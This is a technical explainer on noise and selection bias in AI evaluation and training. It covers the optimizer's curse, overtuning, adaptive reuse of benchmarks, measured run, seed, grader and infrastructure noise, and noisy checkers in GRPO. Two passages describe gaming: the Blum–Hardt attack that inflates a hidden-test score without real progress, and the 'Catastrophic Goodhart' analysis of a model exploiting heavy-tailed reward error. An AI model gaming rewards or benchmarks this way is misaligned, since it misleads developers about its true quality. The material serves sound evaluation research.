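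Usually the versions differ in quality. If their true quality varies with a standard deviation s of 1 point, the scores have a variance of s² + σ² = 3.25 and a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The best of 20 scores is then 1.87 × 1.8, or 3.4 points, above the average. True differences account for 1/3.25, or 31%, of the variance in the scores and, if the distributions are normal, the same share of the winner's lead on average. The winner's true quality is therefore about 1.0 point above the average version's, and the other 2.3 points of its lead are luck.

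| Versions tested | Winner's apparent lead if all are equally good | Winner's apparent lead if quality varies | Winner's true lead if quality varies | True lead of the best version in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 1.8 | 3.2 |

Testing more versions finds better ones, but it also makes the winner's score exaggerate the improvement more. Going from 20 versions to 1,000 raises the winner's true lead by 0.8 points and the lucky part of its score by 1.7. With a fixed number of tests, it can be better to test fewer versions several times each. If a developer can run 80 tests, scoring 80 versions once each yields a winner that is truly 1.3 points better than average. Scoring 20 versions four times each yields one that is 1.5 points better, with 60 fewer versions to train.

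The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their argument does not depend on normal distributions. The winning score is at least as high as the score of the truly best option. If the scores are unbiased, the best option's score equals its true value on average, and that value is at least as high as the winner's true value. The winner's score is therefore too high on average whenever noise can change which option wins.

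### Shrinking the winning score

The remedy is to move each score towards the average of the pool before believing it. If m is that average and y is a version's score, the best estimate of the version's true quality is

m + (y − m)·s²/(s² + σ²).

The fraction has the same form as the Kalman weight P/(P + σ²), but P now stands for the spread of true quality among the candidates instead of the uncertainty about one model. In the example the fraction is 0.31, so a version that scored 3.4 points above average is estimated to be 1.0 points above average. The weight does not depend on how many versions the developer tried, as long as m and s² describe the whole pool, including the failures.

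When every score has the same noise, shrinkage changes the estimates but not their order. When the noise differs between scores, shrinkage can also change which version ranks first. Suppose one version scored 3 points above average in a single test and another averaged 2.5 points above it over four tests. Shrinkage reduces the first version's lead to 0.9 points and the second's to 1.6, so the developer should choose the second version despite its lower raw score.

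The developer can estimate s² by the same subtraction as τ², but a precise estimate takes more candidates than one might expect. A variance estimated from twenty scores is accurate only to within about a third in either direction, so in the example the estimate of s² could easily be anywhere between zero and 2.

### Beating an old record

Many developers make changes one at a time and keep each one that beats the best score so far. If none of the changes has any effect, the best of 20 scores is on average 2.8 points above the model's true quality, because its error is the largest of 20 noise values. The second score beats the first with probability 1/2, the third beats both with probability 1/3, and so on, so the log contains an average of 2.6 false improvements.

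An inflated record also blocks real progress. If the record is 2.8 points too high, a change that truly improves the model by 1 point is accepted only when noise adds at least 1.8 points to its score, which happens about 12% of the time. The developer may conclude that the model has reached its limit.

Retesting the incumbent, the version currently in use, alongside each new candidate removes this problem. The retest's noise did not affect the incumbent's selection, so the new score is right on average. The same 1-point improvement now wins 68% of the time. Changes with no effect win half the time, but they no longer inflate the incumbent's score.

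Even with retesting, not every win is worth accepting, because most changes to a well-tuned model may harm it. If the true effects of proposed changes average −0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point, a developer who accepts every candidate that outscores the retested incumbent loses about 0.04 points of true quality per round. The difference between two scores has a noise variance of 2σ², or 4.5, so by the shrinkage formula a change's expected effect is positive only when its measured lead exceeds 2.25 points. With that threshold, the developer gains 0.025 points per round. Running each test four times lowers the threshold to about 0.6 points and raises the gain to about 0.09.

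### Using one test set many times

Retesting on the same questions averages out the randomness in a model's answers, but not the luck of which questions are in the test. A version that happens to suit those questions will still suit them on a retest, so its score is a biased estimate of how it handles other questions of the same kind. The bias grows when developers use each score to decide what to try next.

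A simplified version of an attack by Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt shows how fast a test score can rise without any real improvement. An attacker submits 100 sets of random answers to a hidden test of 400 yes-or-no questions. The scores average 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, so the best set scores about 56%. The attacker then reverses all the answers in each set that scored below half and takes a majority vote on every question. Each set now agrees with the answer key on about 52% of questions, and the majority vote agrees on about 65%, even though the attacker has learned nothing that would help with new questions.

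In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a defence called the reusable holdout. Developers can access the hidden test data only through a program, which compares each model's score on that data with its score on the training data. If the two scores agree to within a slightly randomised threshold, the program returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the hidden data. Otherwise, it returns the test score with added noise and counts the answer towards a fixed limit. Developers can make a very large number of queries as long as few of them expose overfitting.

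Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder, releases a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin. In the attack above, only about five of the 100 random sets would set a new best score, even without a margin, so the attacker would have few sets to use in the vote. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, compare the test sizes that such guarantees require. The test must grow in proportion to log k to track only the best score among k submissions, as it would if nobody adapted to the results, but in proportion to √k to report every score accurately. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log k but multiplies √k by ten.

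### Why replications found less damage

These results describe the worst case, and benchmarks in ordinary use have stayed more reliable. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) summarises the main replications. Recht and colleagues followed the original collection methods to build new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used for years. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, but differences between the old and new images explained most of the drop, and the models kept their order. Roelofs and colleagues studied more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, where contestants submit repeatedly to one hidden test, and found little sign of serious overfitting.

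One explanation, from Mania and colleagues, is that models trained for the same benchmark make similar mistakes. If two models with 90% accuracy erred independently on 400 questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. If exactly one of them is right on only 5% of questions, the standard deviation is 1.1 points. Chance in the choice of questions mostly raises or lowers similar models' scores together, so picking the highest score inflates it less. The earlier figures for the best of 20 therefore overstate the effect when all the versions answer the same questions in much the same way.

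Blum and Hardt offered another explanation, that researchers who respond mainly to convincing improvements over the best result are in effect running the Ladder. Allouah and Duchi doubt that this protects language-model benchmarks, which report many scores per model. A version with a mediocre average may still be the best yet for someone who cares mostly about coding, and so become a record that others build on. They proved that when users can weight the criteria freely, the required test size grows exponentially with the number of criteria until it reaches the √k level. Only about log k criteria are needed to reach that level.

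They also attacked archived results from four language-model benchmarks. Each simulated submission used a random rule to choose which of two real models answered each question. After up to 32,768 submissions, the attacker combined the promising rules by majority vote. In one version, the attacker saw only new records in the overall score. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. The combined model never truly ranked first. With task scores, it still ranked first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 95% of trials, averaged over the benchmarks, compared with 49% with overall records alone.

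On one benchmark, Allouah and Duchi also withheld every improvement smaller than half a point. False winners fell to 67% of trials with task scores and to 8% with overall records. Larger margins can also hide real improvements. The experiments show that the weakness exists, but ordinary developers do not submit thousands of random combinations, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the weakness affects normal work.

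Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of a more common practice, choosing training settings by their test score. They trained 36,000 models, including small language models of 12 to 142 million parameters fine-tuned on three text tasks. In each run they tried 30 random settings and selected the best one in two ways, by its score on the test data and by its score on separate validation data. They then compared the test scores of the two selected settings. On a paraphrase-detection task the difference averaged between 1.0 and 1.6 points for the eight language models, about as large as the variation between repeated runs. On CIFAR-10 it was below 0.2 points, and in nearly half the runs both methods selected the same setting.

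The order of the models barely changed when all of them were tuned the same way, and Fregonara and colleagues argue that researchers should openly admit to test-set tuning. Unequal tuning can reverse the order. On the paraphrase task, BERT scored 82.3% and DistilBERT 81.3% when both were tuned on validation data, but DistilBERT reached 82.7% when it was tuned on the test set. A developer who tunes a new model on the test set and compares it with an old model that wasn't tuned on it could wrongly conclude that the new model is better. The study used random search, which ignores earlier scores when it picks the next setting, so it measured the effect of selection and hardly any of the effect of adaptation.

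### Overtuning

Records of automated searches let researchers check how often a search ended with the wrong choice. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed seven published collections of such records, mostly for models of tabular data. A hyperparameter is a training setting that the developer fixes in advance, such as the learning rate. Each search tried many configurations, and its incumbent at any time was the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. The collections also included errors on test data that the searches never used.

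Schneider and colleagues define overtuning as the incumbent's test error minus the lowest test error of any incumbent up to that point. It is zero if the search never replaced a configuration with one that had higher test error. To compare tasks, they compute relative overtuning, which divides this difference by the largest improvement in test error that any incumbent achieved over the starting configuration. If a search starts at 20% test error, reaches 16% and ends at 21%, overtuning is 5 points and relative overtuning is 5/4, or 1.25. They call overtuning severe when the relative value is above 1, which means the search finished with a higher test error than it started with.

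About 60% of the runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their improvement, but in 10% the overtuning was severe. These shares leave out the 38.5% of runs in which the test error never improved by more than 0.001, because dividing by such small improvements gives meaningless ratios. The collections differed widely. One showed almost no overtuning, while in two others it appeared in more than half the runs and was severe in more than 15%.

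One collection of 14,400 runs systematically varied the size of the data, the learning method and the validation procedure, which allowed a closer look at the causes of overtuning. Longer searches were more likely to show overtuning, though the effect levelled off. The odds of overtuning were about five times as high for CatBoost, a flexible method based on decision trees, as for a simple linear method. Using 5,000 examples instead of 500 cut the odds by 47%. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the error over 25 different splits of the data, cut them by 38% compared with a single split. Both remedies reduce σ, which the selection formula suggests should reduce overtuning.

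Other remedies had smaller or mixed effects:

- Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to past scores and uses it to pick the next configuration, made overtuning slightly more frequent than random search did, but smaller when it occurred.
- Stopping the search early reduced the size of overtuning a little. It can also end a search before it finds a real improvement.
- Changing the validation split for every configuration helped with single splits scored by one ranking measure, but slightly increased overtuning across all settings.
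- Reserving extra data for the final choice made the chosen models worse in an earlier study by Lévesque, because it left less data for the search.

Schneider and colleagues also suggest choosing the final configuration by the statistical model's prediction instead of the best raw score, which Lévesque had found could improve the result. This is close to shrinkage, since the prediction draws on the scores of similar configurations.

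Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, separated the effect of picking a winner from the effect of a search adapting to its own scores. According to Schneider and colleagues, larger validation sets reduced the selection effect, but the adaptive effect could persist. Noise can also hurt elaborate search methods more than simpler ones. *On noisy evaluation in federated hyperparameter tuning* (Kuo, 2024) describes experiments on models trained across many users' devices, with scores from only 1% of the validation devices and noise added for privacy. Methods that abandon weak candidates after a few rounds of training lost the most, because they make many decisions based on noisy early scores.

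Evidence on language models is thinner. In a bachelor's thesis, *Meta-overfitting and Overtuning of Small Language Models Binary Classification Task Fine-tuning*, Agbaria (2026) ran 480 searches of 30 trials each on models of up to 33 million parameters. Average overtuning was small on both tasks: 0.04 points on the one with 8,980 validation examples and 0.28 points on the one with 1,257, where chance has more influence on each score. Bayesian optimisation led to more overtuning than random search here, but Agbaria warns that the data do not meet the assumptions of the significance tests.

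### When the reward error has heavy tails

In the table of winners, a wider search always raised true quality, however slowly. That result depends on the noise being normally distributed. Suppose each version also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being given 20 extra points by mistake. With 20 versions, the winner's true lead stays at about 1.0 point. With 100, it falls from 1.4 points to 1.3. With 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one version gets the extra points, in which case such a version wins, and the average true lead falls from 1.8 points to about 0.8.

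Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso studied the limit of such a search in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. If X is independent of V and its tail is sufficiently heavier than V's, the average true quality of outputs with a reward above t approaches the average for all outputs as t grows, because an extreme reward is then nearly always due to an extreme error. If instead the tail of X is light enough, as it is for a normal distribution, and V has no upper limit, average true quality rises without limit.

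The same distinction matters in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to maximise a reward learned from people's judgments. Developers usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. They hope a model that stays close to the original cannot exploit errors in the reward.

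This hope can fail when the tails are heavy. Suppose the trained model behaves like the original, except that with probability c/t it produces an output with a reward above t. The average reward then rises by about c. If the original model produces such outputs with probability q, the divergence is roughly (c/t)·log(c/(tq)). This does not vanish for an exponential tail, because log(1/q) grows in proportion to t, but for a heavy tail log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases. Since c can be any number, the average reward can be made as high as one likes with almost no penalty, while true quality may be no better than before. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when X and V are independent and both have light tails, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit, again provided that V is unbounded above.

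They then examined two open reward models. Rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. A targeted search for token sequences with extreme rewards found none that would let a model raise its average reward much with little divergence. Producing the best sequence 1% of the time would have added about 13 units of divergence and less than 0.03 to the average reward. However, the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that its error is light-tailed.

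Kwa and colleagues prove that, in the heavy-tailed case, models with high reward and no extra quality exist close to the original, but they do not claim that a training algorithm will find them. A bounded reward, such as a checker's pass or fail, rules this failure out. Their favourable result requires errors that are independent of true quality, and they expect real reward models to violate this requirement.

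## How noisy AI evaluations are: measurements

The worked examples so far have assumed 1.5 points of noise in a test score. Researchers have measured the actual noise by repeating a test, or a whole training run, without intentionally changing anything. Their results depend on what they repeated. Retraining the model, rewording the questions or changing the grader can move a score much more than giving a frozen model the same test twice.

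### Running the same test twice

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check whether a fix works. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the program that lets it run commands and edit files. The study ran all twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds and two sampling settings ten times on every problem, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The standard deviation of scores between runs of the same combination ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

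Half of these combinations ran at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most probable next token (a word or part of one), yet repeated runs still differed. Rounding errors vary with the hardware and with how a server groups requests, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model chooses. In two runs on a bug in the web framework Django, the same model produced the same first 93 tokens. In one run it then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and fixed the bug. Results can vary widely on long tasks. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) describes an office-software task on which one model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs, although the software started from an identical state each time.

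Only tasks that a model solves on some attempts and fails on others contribute to this noise. A task with success probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. In one combination, the average score was 34.4%. If every task had been equally hard, the noise would have been √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points. The measured noise was 1.5 points, which corresponds to about half the variance. The other half reflects differences in difficulty between tasks and would add noise only if someone drew a new set of 500 tasks.

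A developer can estimate run noise from as few as two runs by counting the tasks whose result changed. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail in two runs of one model at temperature 0, and 12.7% switched for a second model. If a task passes with probability p, its variance is p(1 − p) and two runs disagree on it with probability 2p(1 − p). The average variance per task for the first model is therefore half of 11.5%, and a 500-task test with the same disagreement rate would have noise of √(0.0575/500), or 1.1 points. This assumes that tasks vary independently, and the true noise is higher if all the tasks in one project can fail together.

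Counting task by task also gives a far more precise estimate of noise than taking the standard deviation of a few total scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs of 100 questions and found that the estimate from total scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

### Noise between checkpoints

Scores also move from one checkpoint to the next near the end of training, when the model is barely improving. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used this movement to identify which benchmarks developers can trust when making decisions with small models. Their data cover 30 benchmarks and 465 language models (the abstract counts 375), with 60 million to 32 billion parameters. Over the last 30 checkpoints of training, the scores of 1-billion-parameter models on ARC Challenge, a set of science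 questions, spanned 1.7 points. Thirty independent, normally distributed readings span about 4.1 standard deviations on average, so this range corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.4 points.

Heineman and colleagues define noise as the standard deviation of a model's last few checkpoint scores, divided by their mean. They define signal as the largest difference between the scores of any two models trained with similar computing power, divided by the mean score. Suppose 25 such models score between 30% and 36% on a benchmark, with a mean of 33%, and each model's last few checkpoint scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The signal is 6/33 and the noise is 0.5/33, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 12.

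The researchers tested the signal-to-noise ratio on the common decision of which training data to use. They used models of several sizes trained on each of 25 collections of text. A benchmark's decision accuracy is the share of pairs of collections for which the one that gave the better small model also gave the better 1-billion-parameter model. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal alone and noise alone had little correlation with it. Even a benchmark with little noise is no use for choosing between models if they all get nearly the same score.

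To check whether checkpoint noise can stand in for other kinds, the team also trained 20 models that differed only in their random starting weights or in the order of the training data. Benchmarks with more checkpoint noise also had more noise from starting weights (R² of 0.82) and data order (0.86). A developer can therefore use one training run to identify which benchmarks are likely to be noisy between seeds, though the amount of noise between seeds may differ from the amount between checkpoints.

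Heineman and colleagues then tried to reduce the noise. One of their methods scored a model by the probability it gave to the correct answer, measured in bits per byte of text, instead of marking its answers right or wrong. This raised the signal-to-noise ratio of MBPP, a programming benchmark, from 2.0 to 41.8 and improved decision accuracy on 90% of the benchmarks.

The researchers also averaged the scores of the last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. When they used 60-million-parameter models to predict the ranking of 1-billion-parameter models, averaging raised decision accuracy on the combined score for all 30 tasks from 68.9% to 71.3%. Most of the gain came from averaging the small models' scores. On individual benchmarks, decision accuracy usually changed by less than one point, and on a few it fell slightly. Averaging also improved forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter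 model's score on 20 of the 30 tasks. These gains are small, but they require only extra tests of checkpoints that the developer has already saved. Because those checkpoints all come from one training run, averaging them cannot remove the variation caused by that run's random seed.

### Training again with another seed

Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent several weeks comparing training data and schedules by accuracy on a 1,000-item test. They then trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, which set the starting weights of the added layers and the order of the examples. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

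The standard deviation of those three scores is 4.4 points. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the test's sampling error at ±3.4 points and describe training variation as roughly twice as large. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the sampling standard deviation is 1.7 points, and the standard deviation across seeds is about 2.5 times that. Three runs give only an imprecise estimate, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos's 95% interval for the standard deviation across seeds is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

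Calling this noise also hides what happened in the bad run. It scored 35.6% on logic questions, while the other two runs scored 56.2% and 54.0%. If the test's three subjects count equally, that gap accounts for about 6.5 of the 7.6 points by which it trailed them overall. It also failed to write its answer in the requested form on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% in the other runs. The model seems to have an occasional failure mode. If so, a normal distribution describes its variation across seeds badly, and a developer could easily see two good runs and conclude that training is stable.

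The control overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down, because every difference they had credited to better data or a better schedule was smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds. In a separate test, training on 15,607 examples selected for reasoning quality gave a score of 69.5%, compared with 69.0% for the same number drawn at random.

In the one accuracy result that survived, models trained only on examples with written-out reasoning averaged 73.6% over six runs, while those that had a second phase with ordinary conversations averaged 66.7% over nine. A permutation test, which measures how often a random division of the 15 scores would produce a gap this large, gave p = 0.0008. But the runs also differed in their training data, and a test that allowed for this gave p = 0.125. That test had almost no power, since its lowest possible p-value was 0.0625. The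 direction of the difference is probably right, but p = 0.0008 overstates the evidence for it.

The findings about the models' behaviour were more consistent across seeds. All three seeds produced a model that reasoned in Greek, with median reasoning lengths of 132, 148 and 152 words. A single training run can therefore be enough to establish some effects, while others need many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per configuration to confirm a 6.3-point difference in accuracy and about 40 to confirm a 3.2-point difference.

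Seed variation is the adjustment error τ from the earlier sections. If τ really is about 4 points for this model, retraining it as a last correction would be worthwhile only for deviations larger than that.

### Wording and graders

Benchmarks usually include only one wording of each question, and a different wording can change a model's answer. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, along with about 20 rewordings of each problem that had the same correct answer. They counted a problem as solved in the worst case if the model answered every version correctly, and in the best case if it answered any version correctly. The gap between the two scores averaged 74.7 points. Phi-4, which scored 93.4% on the original school mathematics problems, scored 38.2% in the worst case and 99.2% in the best.

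These figures are extremes and can't serve as a standard deviation. A model that answered each version correctly with probability 0.95, independently of the wording, would get all 21 right only 34% of the time. Thakur and colleagues set the temperature to 0 and assumed this removed the noise between runs, but the coding experiments suggest that some remained. Part of the effect is certainly due to wording, because different models lost the most answers to the same kinds of rewording. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the variance due to wording from that due to question difficulty, and finds that rewording can change which model ranks higher.

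Graders also add noise. Many tests use a language model to mark the answers, and the score depends on which model is used and what instructions it receives. When Thakur and colleagues replaced the models that wrote, checked and marked their rewordings, the share of problems that rewording turned from right to wrong fell from 45.9% to 34.0%. That difference is well outside the margin of about 4 points they give for each figure. The ranking of the tested models by fragility hardly changed.

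Using data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, Messing (2026) showed in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that nominal 95% confidence intervals which ignore these choices cover the true value less often as the number of test items grows. This happens because adding items narrows the interval but doesn't move it closer to the true value if the grader is biased.

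Suppose different graders' scores for the same answers vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 400 items and a score near 50%, the sampling error is 2.5 points, and a 95% interval based on that error alone covers the true value 87% of the time. With 10,000 items, the sampling error is 0.5 points and coverage falls to about 37%. Spreading the same number of calls across several graders and instructions gives more accurate scores. Messing reports that this roughly halved the error in estimated scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, at no extra cost.

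Some grader errors are too consistent to average out. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) reports that language models' annotations shifted by 12–13 points when definitions were unclear and by 69–85 points when the context changed. The study classifies shifts this large as systematic error, which can reverse a conclusion as well as obscure it.

### The computing environment

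A coding agent's score also depends on the machine it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* reports a 6-point gap on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line tasks, between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources (p < 0.01). According to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026), Anthropic compared six set-ups. Allowing up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious failures. Beyond that, extra resources helped agents solve problems they had not solved before. The 6-point gap therefore reflects both unreliable measurement and a real change in what the agent could do.

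Faulty environments can also change which questions a test contains. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure difficulties. A model's score on the full test could lie anywhere in a range of 4.6 percentage points, depending on how it would have done on the other 23 problems.

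### Adding the variances

If the sources of variation are independent, their variances add. For a model tested K times on N questions, the variance of its average score is

D/N + P/(NK) + w² + g² + e² + τ².

Here D is the variance of the questions' success probabilities, which reflects how much the questions differ in difficulty, and P is the average of p(1 − p) over the questions. The terms w, g and e are the standard deviations due to the choice of wording, grader and computing environment. Repeating the test reduces only the second term. To reduce τ², the developer has to average over several training runs. To reduce the noise from wording, grader and environment, the developer has to average over several of each.

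The total noise depends mostly on its largest source. Question choice and run noise each contribute 1.5 points and the seed contributes 4.4, so the total is √(1.5² + 1.5² + 4.4²), or 4.9 points. Repeating the test until run noise disappears would lower the total only to 4.6.

If a developer adjusts one model round after round and keeps the questions, wording, grader and machines the same, the errors from those sources are mostly bias rather than noise. The σ in the earlier formulas is then just √(P/(NK)), so the assumed 1.5 points matches the median that Bjarnason and colleagues measured for a single run. If the developer changes the grader or the machines between rounds, the bias changes too, and that shift looks like a change in the model.

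### Why paired comparison leaves seed noise in place

When two models answer the same questions, a developer can compare them question by question. Write A and B for their scores on one question. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

Mania and colleagues observed that similar models make similar mistakes. The covariance between two such models' scores on the same questions is therefore positive, and much of the noise from the choice of questions cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Run noise doesn't cancel, because the two models make their random choices separately, but averaging over repeated runs reduces it.

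Wang measured these effects in more than 100,000 pairs of models. The standard error of a paired difference was typically about the same as that of a single model's score, and an unpaired difference has √2 times that error. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models' scores must differ by 11 points for p < 0.05 without pairing. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

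A training seed changes the model itself, which can move many answers in the same direction. In the Greek study, one change of seed cut a model's success on logic statements whose correct answer was "true" from 84.7% to 17.3%. When two models are compared, their seeds are separate, so a shift like this appears in full in the difference between their scores. Adding questions does not reduce it. If each recipe's score has a standard deviation of τ across seeds, comparing one training run of each leaves a variance of 2τ² in the difference, however long the test is.

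Wang's formula for run noise assumes that chance affects each question independently, and he warns that training seeds violate this assumption. When he compared models that differed only in their seed, significant differences appeared more often than the formula predicts on one question-answering benchmark and less often on another. A significant paired test can show that one trained model is better than another, but not that its training recipe is better.

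### The smallest difference a 500-item test can detect

For a developer to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, the difference must be at least 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). For example, a 500-item test might have 1.5 points of run noise and another 1.5 points from the choice of questions, as in the coding example.

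When each model is run once, run noise of 1.5 points per score produces √2 × 1.5, or 2.1 points, of noise in the difference between two scores. The question noise left after pairing depends on how similar the models are. Wang found it was about a sixth of the run noise for two models trained from the same checkpoint and tested on SWE-bench Verified. For different finished models on a mathematics benchmark, it was typically less than half the run noise, so the table cautiously uses half. The last row assumes that one model is trained from each recipe and adds 1 point of seed variation per recipe.

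| Comparison | Detectable difference, one run each (points) | Detectable difference, five runs each (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two models, different questions | 8.4 | 6.5 |
| Two unrelated models, same questions | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| Two models from the same checkpoint, same questions | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Two recipes from the same checkpoint, same questions | 7.2 | 4.9 |

When a developer compares two versions of the same model, a single run can detect only differences of at least 6.0 points, so a 3-point lead is weak evidence. Five runs lower that threshold to 2.8 points. To compare two recipes, the developer would do better to train five models from each and test every model once, which lowers the threshold to 3.3 points but requires far more training. With only one model per recipe and the 4.4-point seed variation of the Greek study, even five test runs would detect only differences of about 18 points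 or more.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a developer needs 9 runs per agent to detect a 2-point improvement and 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. This covers only the 500 problems in the test. To conclude that an agent is also better on other problems of the same kind, the developer has to add the question noise. With 36 runs, the smallest detectable difference between two models from the same checkpoint is then about 1.4 points.

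### What a published error bar includes

The usual error bar comes from √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is now the overall score. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) introduces the problem as luck in the choice of questions. But when the model answers each question once, the formula also covers run noise, because p(1 − p) equals D + P. The formula doesn't cover noise from the wording, grader, computing environment or training seed.

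Papers report this noise differently. Wang points out that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used this formula without pairing, which gave 95% intervals of around 7 points either way on some tests and made the comparisons needlessly weak. The paper on Terminal-Bench based its intervals on variation between runs, which leaves out the noise from the choice of questions. Many agent studies run each task once and report no interval. Comparing two scores requires knowing which method each paper used, since ±2 points can describe either variation between repeated runs or variation from the choice of questions.

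## Training with noisy rewards: controlled experiments

Noise in a reward affects a model directly, because the training algorithm changes the model's weights after every batch of rewards, whereas noise in a test score affects the model only if a developer acts on the score. Researchers can also add errors to a reward at a known rate and compare the result with training on correct rewards. Nearly all the experiments below use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checker marks each answer right or wrong.

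### How GRPO turns marks into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, compares a model's answers to the same problem with one another. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem, often eight.
2. The checker gives each answer a mark of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each mark and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
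4. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

If three of eight answers are right, the average mark is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each right answer then has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. If all eight answers get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the weights.

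Developers usually restrain training with clipping and a KL penalty. Clipping stops an update from pushing a token's probability further once it has changed by a set proportion, often 20%. The KL penalty keeps the model close to the original.

### Why random errors multiply the signal by J

Suppose the checker accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, and that its errors depend on nothing else. A right answer then has an average mark of 1 − b and a wrong one an average mark of a. The difference is

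J = 1 − a − b.

A perfect checker has a difference of 1, so random errors multiply the signal by J. Subtracting the group's average removes anything that raises all the marks equally, so at this step a lenient checker is no better than a strict one with the same J.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effect of noise depend on how often the model is right. In a large group, the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by J/√(q(1 − q)), where q is the average mark. For a checker with a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, J is 0.7. When the model gets three answers in eight right, the noisy signal is about 0.7 times the clean one, which matches J. When it gets 95% right, the noisy signal is only 0.36 times the clean one, because false rejections hide the rare mistakes that would stand out if all marks were correct. Random errors therefore slow the last stage of learning most.

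### J for two checkers

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined two checkers on 500 answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. One checker used rules to compare the final answer with the reference, and the other was a language model. They report that the rules produced 10.4% false negatives (right answers rejected) and no false positives (wrong answers accepted), while the language model produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives. Putting these numbers into the formula gives a J of 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the language model.

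Both values are too high because they use percentages of all 500 answers, whereas J is calculated from the share of right answers that the checker rejected and the share of wrong answers that it accepted. The rules rejected 52 right answers, so their J is 0.90 if all 500 answers were right and lower otherwise. The language model rejected 81 right answers and accepted 168 wrong ones. Its J is highest, at about 0.04, if about 205 answers were right and 295 wrong, which gives error rates of 40% and 57%. With 300 right answers, J would be −0.11. The language model therefore preserved almost none of the signal on these answers, although the original percentages suggested that it preserved half.

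Other measurements use the correct denominators. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers accept 86–93% of right answers in mathematics and very few wrong ones, so J is slightly below 0.9. On general science questions they accept only 35–58% of right answers. One reward model for mathematics accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, for a J of 0.59.

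### The prediction for J above, at and below zero

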